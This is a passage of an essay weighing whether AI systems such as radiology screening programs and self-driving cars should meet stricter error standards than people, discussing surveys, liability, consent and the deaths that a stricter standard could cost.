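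The two surveys may disagree because their methods differed. The Danish staff, who were judging their own profession, answered the question about people and then the one about AI, which invites a comparison. For most tasks, the German survey asked each respondent about either algorithms or experts, not both. The German answers may also reflect what people wish for more than what they would tolerate. For example, 61% of respondents overestimated the accuracy of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit another crime.

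Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* and concluded that people would tolerate automated cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's record on injury crashes would meet that standard, but its cars have not driven far enough to show whether they meet it for deaths.

### Whether AI should have to meet a stricter standard

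Two of the Swedish women said they were stricter about AI because a fault in an AI system could affect patients everywhere, while a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day affects only a few patients. This is true, but a shared fault raises expected harm only if harm grows faster than the number of failures. When a program misses many cancers, each miss is no worse for the patient than if it were the only one, unless the program has also replaced the second reader who might have found the cancer.

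Requiring an AI system to make fewer errors also does little to protect against a fault shared by every copy of it. A program that makes half as many errors as radiologists can still fail in every hospital on the same day. Introducing the program gradually and keeping a backup that doesn't depend on it would be more effective.

Another argument for strictness is that nobody can punish a machine, but the people and companies that build and use it can pay damages, and courts have begun to hold some of them liable. Participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' study mostly agreed that chatbots have little responsibility for what they do (an average rating of 2.53 out of 7), and many pointed to the people who build and use them. If a company can escape liability, it has less reason to prevent mistakes, which is a good argument for changing the law. Lowering the permitted error rate from 11% to 7%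 would still leave the victims of the remaining mistakes with nobody to hold responsible.

The objection that people haven't consented to the risk is harder to dismiss. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with automated cars, and patients may not know that a program has read their X-rays. People hit by drunk drivers didn't consent either, but even a safer system can harm people who would otherwise have been fine. For example, a screening program might reduce missed cancers from 100 to 70, yet 20 of those 70 might be cancers that a radiologist would have found.

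If nobody could have predicted who those 20 patients would be, the program lowered everyone's risk in advance, and all of them would have had good reason to agree to it. But if the 20 all belong to one identifiable group, that group may have good reason to refuse. Even a low average error rate doesn't show which is the case, so regulators would need separate rates for different groups of patients.

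The main argument against a stricter standard for AI is that it can lead to more deaths. Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, considers errors by language models unavoidable but warns against double standards where software performs better and more safely than people. Under the limits that the Danish staff chose, a hospital would reject a program that was wrong in 9% of cases and accept a person who was wrong in 11%, which would mean 20 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

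With cars, the harm could be much greater. At the 2025 US rate, human drivers would cause about 110 deaths in 10 billion miles. A self-driving fleet that was twice as safe would cause about 55, but it would fail a requirement to be four times as safe. Keeping it off the road would therefore lead to about 55 more deaths over that distance.

This argument is strong if the system does less harm, which a lower error rate doesn't prove. If the program's errors in the hospital example were 30% more harmful than a person's, its expected harm would be slightly higher (9 × 1.3 = 11.7, against 11). With a new fleet of cars, nobody knows the death rate until it has driven hundreds of millions of miles. It is therefore reasonable to require a new system to do clearly better on the harms we can already measure, in case its rare failures are worse than expected. But the required margin should shrink as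 evidence accumulates. A permanent requirement to be four times as safe would keep the fleet off the road even after everyone knew that it halved deaths.
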